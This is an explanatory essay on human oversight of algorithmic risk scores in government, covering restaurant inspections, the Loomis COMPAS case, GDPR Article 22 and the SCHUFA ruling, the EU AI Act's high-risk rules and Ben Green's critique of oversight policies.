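These tests don't measure whether departing from the lists made inspections fairer. The 2019 version found that both algorithms ranked restaurants with ethnic cuisine higher than inspectors did, and some inspection departments worry about targeting such restaurants. If inspectors had been stricter with these restaurants in the past, an algorithm that learned from the violations they recorded would send more inspectors there. Departing from its list would then make inspections fairer, even if it uncovered fewer violations.

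### What other inspection departments do

Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments, and all of them, like Boston's, left inspectors considerable authority over which places to visit. The 2022 draft gives more detail on the first 29, which covered 37 cities. Three-quarters of these were behind on their inspections. Only seven used data to set priorities, and those that had tried sophisticated models had gone back to simpler ones. Most of the others believed they lacked the data or technical skill, although all of them had records of past inspections, which were enough for Boston's simple algorithm.

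Managers defended inspectors' discretion with examples of things a model might miss. Restaurants near a baseball stadium may fall behind on hygiene when the season starts. A burger at a busy chain sits out for 15 or 20 minutes, while one at a quiet family restaurant may sit out all day, so the same temperature problem is more dangerous at the family restaurant. These are plausible reasons to overrule a list, but the Boston data suggest inspectors don't necessarily overrule it for such reasons.

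In one department, 39 percent of the 36 inspectors had never used the recommendations, and only 17 percent of those who had did so every week, although the department said that its algorithms found more violations than inspectors did. Yet when the department surveyed the inspectors, few called the tool useless, and almost half called it useful or extremely useful. An opinion survey would have made the tool seem much more influential to managers than a record of who opened it.

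### Whether to look, and how hard

When inspectors departed from the algorithm's list, the results seem to have been better in Senegal and worse in Boston, most likely because of differences in the data. Boston had years of results from earlier inspections, which directly measured what the city wanted to predict. Senegal had few usable audit results, and its inspectors often knew things about firms that no database recorded. Requiring inspectors to follow the list would therefore have made more sense in Boston than in Senegal.

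Such a rule would be hard to enforce because inspectors, unlike judges, can reject a suggestion by never getting to it. A judge at a bail hearing has to decide the case in front of her, and the court records her decision, so researchers can count her overrides. Boston's inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, so a restaurant that an inspector had deliberately avoided looked the same as one she had no time for.

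Effort is even harder to observe, and it affects the results used to judge the algorithm. Suppose an inspector has two lists of 100 firms, one her own and one from an algorithm, and half the firms on each are evading tax. She carefully audits 80 firms from her own list and catches three-quarters of the evaders among them, or 30 firms. She audits 60 from the algorithm's list more casually and catches half of the evaders among them, or 15. The lists were equally good, but the audits from the algorithm's list caught half as many evaders. Counting only the audits she carried out does not correct the mistake, because her hit rate is still lower for the algorithm's list, at 25 percent compared with 37.5 percent.

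The tax authority may also use those records to train its next risk score. The new model would then rate the kinds of firms the algorithm chose as fairly honest, when the inspector had barely looked. A judge's decisions distort the data too, but a judge who releases someone does not also decide how carefully to check whether he comes back to court.

An agency could reduce this problem by hiding from inspectors where each case came from, as DWP does with benefit advances. This works only if inspectors chose none of the cases themselves, because they would recognize their own. The agency could also have a second inspector repeat a random sample of audits without knowing the first one's findings, to check whether the first missed more in the algorithm's cases.

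A shorter list would also help. If inspectors have time to visit 20 restaurants and the list contains 20, a manager can ask about any they skip. But when Boston's inspectors fell behind, the city put the restaurants they had not visited back on the next list, which could then contain as many as 47.

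## What the law requires of the human decision

Boston's inspectors could skip a restaurant on their list without giving anyone a reason. Courts and lawmakers have worried more about officials who accept whatever a computer produces. They usually allow the score on condition that a person makes the decision. How much this protects anyone depends on what that person has to do and which decision the condition covers.

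### Loomis: considering a score without relying on it

The best-known American ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

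Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, partly because he could not check the score's accuracy. The company behind COMPAS kept the formula's weights secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, which included 12 arrests. That would have let him catch a wrong arrest count, but not a formula that gave arrests too much weight. Wisconsin had not yet tested how well COMPAS predicted re-offending among its own population.

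Loomis also objected that the score described a group of similar people, when he had a right to an individual sentence. The court agreed that the score described a group, but held that a judge who weighed it along with other facts was still sentencing an individual. Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took gender into account. The court accepted the use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate. He had not brought an equal protection claim, under which accurate statistics may not be a good enough reason to treat men and women differently.

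All the justices upheld the sentence, but they limited how judges may use a risk score. Judges may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as it is not the "determinative factor". They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

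These limits are hard to apply together. For someone in Loomis's position, deciding that he can't be supervised safely in the community amounts to sending him to prison. The court also approved of using scores to divert low-risk people from prison, as Virginia does. But judges there seem to have sentenced defendants more harshly because they weren't recommended for diversion, even though the scores were meant only to help low-risk people.

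It is even harder to tell whether a score was determinative. The sentencing judge said at a later hearing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it, and the Supreme Court believed him. That is plausible, since Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But the judge never had to sentence Loomis without the score, and he made this claim at a hearing about whether his own sentence should stand.

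Wisconsin requires defendants to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a judge relied on an improper factor. This is hard to do with a risk score. Even if scores change 5 of every 100 sentences, the judge in each of those five cases can still point to a serious crime or a bad record. A randomized trial like the one in Dane County can show that a tool changed some decisions but not which ones, so a defendant could not use it to prove that the score had decided his case.

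Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. Judges therefore know which word to use, but it would be hard to tell from a transcript whether a judge had considered the score or relied on it.

### Do warnings change what judges do?

The court also required any sentencing report that contains a COMPAS assessment to list these limits and give five warnings:

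- The developer has kept secret how COMPAS weighs the facts and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

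Loomis's case is a reason to doubt that warnings work. His report already said that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still told the judge that the scores were factors in determining the appropriate sentence, and the judge cited them when he refused probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court treated the warning as evidence that the judge had known their limits rather than disregarded them.

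The new warnings also tell a judge little about how to adjust a score. If a Black defendant scores 8 out of 10, the judge learns that the tool may be unfair to minorities, but not whether to treat the 8 as a 7 or a 4. Because the wording is the same in every report, judges will probably stop reading it. The court expected the warnings to help judges give scores the right weight but cited no evidence that they would. A court system could test this by adding error rates to the warnings in a random half of reports and comparing the sentences.

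Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would require more of judges than a printed warning does, because they would have to learn something about the tool. But Abrahamson also reported that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Her colleagues then refused to accept a brief from the company that made it. If the state's highest court did not understand the tool, a busy trial judge probably won't either.

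### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The European Union has a more general rule in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police, prosecutors and prisons.

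The word "solely" in Article 22 GDPR could let an agency avoid the right by having an official click a button. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a set of London barristers, calls the word a long-standing concern. Joint guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2018 partly address this by requiring human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The official must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, an official who routinely applies the computer's output does not count as human involvement.

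Under these guidelines, pressing a button to accept the computer's decision, as Dutch student grant officers did in the early 1980s, would probably not count as human involvement. The guidelines are less helpful when officials think about each case but nearly always agree with the score.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit case usually called SCHUFA after the German company involved. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information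 and that lenders made the decisions.

The Court of Justice rejected this argument. It gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automatic. It also found that the score affected people significantly because, according to the referring German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court of Justice concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

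If the court had not treated the score itself as a decision, people in OQ's position would have had no one to ask how their scores were calculated. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could have refused to explain it on the grounds that the lender had made the decision. Under the ruling, producing such a score is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, and the scoring company must give people meaningful information about the logic behind the score.

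As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the court accepted the German court's description of how much the scores influenced banks, without investigating it. Banks might have refused some of the same people anyway, based on their income and debts. If later courts judge influence by how often officials follow a score, an office where careful officials use an accurate tool could look the same as one where officials follow every score automatically.

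### What SCHUFA means for an office that scores and decides

It is unclear whether the ruling covers a tax or benefits office, which usually calculates the score and makes the decision itself. The office could argue that the gap that worried the court does not arise, because a claimant can challenge the official's decision and demand an explanation from the same office, which has all the information. The court did stress that three parties were involved, and its answer refers specifically to a credit agency that passes a score to someone else.

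A claimant could reply that the court's definition of a decision does not depend on whether the scorer and the decision-maker belong to the same organisation, and that a low score harms her just as much when the office's own computer produces it. This reading seems to fit the purpose of Article 22 better, since an agency could otherwise avoid the ruling by doing its scoring in-house. But the office's argument is closer to what the court decided.

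The answer may also depend on which decision the claimant challenges. Suppose software flags 100 claims and stops payment on all of them while officials investigate, and the officials find a problem with 30. They cleared the other 70, so they are not just following the score when they decide who is entitled to benefits. But no person decided to stop the payments. If a claimant can't pay her rent while she waits, the suspension could well count as a significant decision made by software alone. A flag that leads only to a phone call probably would not count.

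The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that Article 22 did not apply to the childcare benefits model, because officials reviewed the applications it selected. SCHUFA makes that conclusion less secure, because when an application went to an official on account of its score, the model alone had selected it, and payment could stop during the checks.

Even if Article 22 applies, an office may still be able to use such a model. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the uses a national law may authorize. That law must then provide safeguards, including the right to give one's side, to contest the decision and to have a person intervene. These rights help people who know about the decision and have time to contest it.

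Article 22 also restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Citizenship is not classed as sensitive data, so this restriction would not have ruled out the Dutch citizenship indicator, which the authority found unlawful on other grounds.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained what people can find out about an automated decision, in a case about the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of her credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the agency had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested telling her how the result would have changed if her data had been different. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court,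 which decides what the person may see.

Such an explanation would have been very useful to the Dutch parents whom the childcare benefits model flagged, but they would have been entitled to it only if Article 22 applied to their cases.

These rules may change. The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that negotiations were still going on in the summer of 2026.

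### The AI Act covers the flag as well as the decision

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids part of the problem with "solely" because it classes some uses of AI as high-risk whether or not a person makes the final decision. It imposes duties on the developers of these systems and the organizations that use them. The Act's *Annex III* lists the high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples involving public benefits.

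| Use | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Flagging benefit claims for possible fraud | Yes, even if a case handler then decides |
| Choosing which case handler receives a claim | No, if the system does not assess the claim |
| Choosing tax returns to audit | Probably not |
| Estimating who will re-offend, for police or prisons | Yes, unless the Act bans it |
| Helping a judge interpret facts or apply the law to them | Yes |

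The Commission includes fraud flags because a flag determines whether a claimant faces further scrutiny, delay or suspension. This reasoning fits the evidence from welfare agencies better than Article 22 does, since much of the harm there happened before an official made a decision. The Commission also published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, such guidelines are not binding, though national regulators are expected to follow them.

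Annex III does not mention tax, and the Act's preamble says that systems for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as law enforcement. The Dutch tax office could therefore have to meet the high-risk duties for a model that selects childcare benefit claims but not for one that selects income tax returns. The EU AI Act's *Recital 58* explains that benefits are covered because claimants typically depend on the money and are in a vulnerable position toward the authorities. A shopkeeper whom the tax office wrongly suspects may be vulnerable too.

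The Act also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. The €3,000 threshold that the Dutch tax office used to refuse payment plans would therefore probably not count as AI, despite the damage it did.

### Article 14 and human oversight

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

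Most of these requirements concern what overseers are able to do, not what they achieve. A benefits office could train its caseworkers, warn them about automation bias and put an override button on the screen. If the caseworkers then accepted 98 of every 100 wrong flags, the office could still argue that it had done everything Article 14 lists. A regulator could answer that such oversight is not "effective", but the article does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. Telling officials to remain aware of automation bias is also much like the warnings in Wisconsin.

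### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

In one case, the AI Act goes beyond requiring human oversight and bans the system: AI may not predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction relies solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. The preamble lists nationality, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that may not be the only basis for a prediction. The ban does not cover tools that help a person assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts.

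A police force therefore can't use AI to draw up a list of future burglars from people's debts and addresses. A tool like Catalonia's RisCanvi is more likely to count as high-risk than as banned, because it assesses people whom a court has already convicted and draws on their records and interviews. The word "solely" is a problem here too, because a developer might try to avoid the ban by adding one relevant fact to a profile.

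Whether the ban applies also depends on what designers say their model predicts. The Dutch childcare model used citizenship and the number of children, but the tax office insisted that it predicted incorrect applications, not fraud. On that description, the model would probably fall outside the ban.

### When the duties apply

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow on August 2, 2026, but a few days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. They were delayed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

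Systems already in use before December 2027 have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A benefits office that introduced a fraud model in 2026 could run it for four years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it made no significant changes to its design. An office that found a bias and substantially redesigned its model in 2028 would have to comply at once. This gives agencies a reason to delay fixing a system that works badly, though the rule makes sense for one that works well.

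### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful involvement and what does not.

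The British definition is clearer than the EU's, but whether a decision counts as solely automated matters less in Britain. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, whereas the British law generally permits them if the organization tells people about the decision and lets them comment, contest it and get a human to intervene. An agency whose decisions are solely automated therefore usually has to provide safeguards rather than stop making them. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

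Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, describes meaningful involvement in much the same way as the EU guidelines. Reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation instead of applying it routinely, and they need the authority and competence to go against it.

By this standard, DWP has a strong case that its caseworkers make the decision when they review flagged requests for benefit advances, because they never see the score. But the software pauses the payment before a caseworker looks at the request. If a court treated the pause as a separate decision, no human would have been involved in it, and DWP's best defense would be that a typical delay of one day is not significant. That defense would have been much weaker against the claimants whose payments DWP once suspended for months. Those claimants might cite SCHUFA to argue that the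 flag itself was the decision, but British courts do not have to follow that ruling.

### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks lawmakers rely too heavily on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some, like Article 22, restrict solely automated decisions. Others emphasize that officials keep their discretion, as *Loomis* does, or call for meaningful human input, as the British law now does. Green argues that all of them depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't provide.

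Part of that evidence comes from experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. They gave people recruited online a risk score and asked them to predict what defendants would do. The score improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. Green told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, that a tool can do well on measures of accuracy and fairness and still fail because its users misunderstand the information or don't want it.

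His second argument is that oversight rules make bad tools seem acceptable. If an official is formally in charge, an agency can introduce a questionable system and blame the official when it goes wrong. The cases in earlier sections support him. Because judges could weigh it against other facts, the Wisconsin court allowed a secret tool that nobody had validated in the state. ICE's software could not recommend release, and the agency defended it by saying that its staff still made the decisions. DWP considered discrimination a minimal concern partly because a person always decides.

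Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

There are good replies to Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Child protection screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and a trial in Colorado found fewer injuries among children when caseworkers could see the children's scores. Green's participants were amateurs working from short descriptions, while the caseworkers had information about each family that the tool lacked. But the judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study were also professionals with extra information, and most of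 them did worse than the tool when they overruled it. Oversight seems to work in some offices and fail in others, which weakens Green's general claim but strengthens his case for testing oversight in each office.

Another objection is that he asks for proof only from agencies that want to change something. Officials in Dakar undervalued expensive villas for years without having to show that their judgment worked. If a new tool needs evidence and approval while the old practice needs neither, a bad practice may survive because nobody has the means to test its replacement. It would be fairer to compare decisions made with and without the tool, and use whichever method works better.

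Testing is also slow. The Dane County trial began in 2017, and its researchers published their main results in 2024. A small benefits office could not run a study like that before every purchase, but it could set targets in advance and try a tool on a random sample of cases for a limited period, much as Amsterdam did with its welfare model.

Public approval is the weaker half of the proposal. In Pennsylvania, hostile public testimony led to a sentencing tool that judges ignored. In the Netherlands, politicians wanted tougher action against benefit fraud, so the childcare benefits model might well have won a vote in 2013.

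Human involvement can also be worthwhile even if officials rarely catch a tool's mistakes. A mother about to lose her benefit may want someone to listen to her explanation and be answerable for the decision. Green's argument doesn't refute this, because he criticizes oversight as a way of controlling errors. But she gains little from being heard if the official can't change the result, as Dutch parents found when officials believed the law required full repayment.
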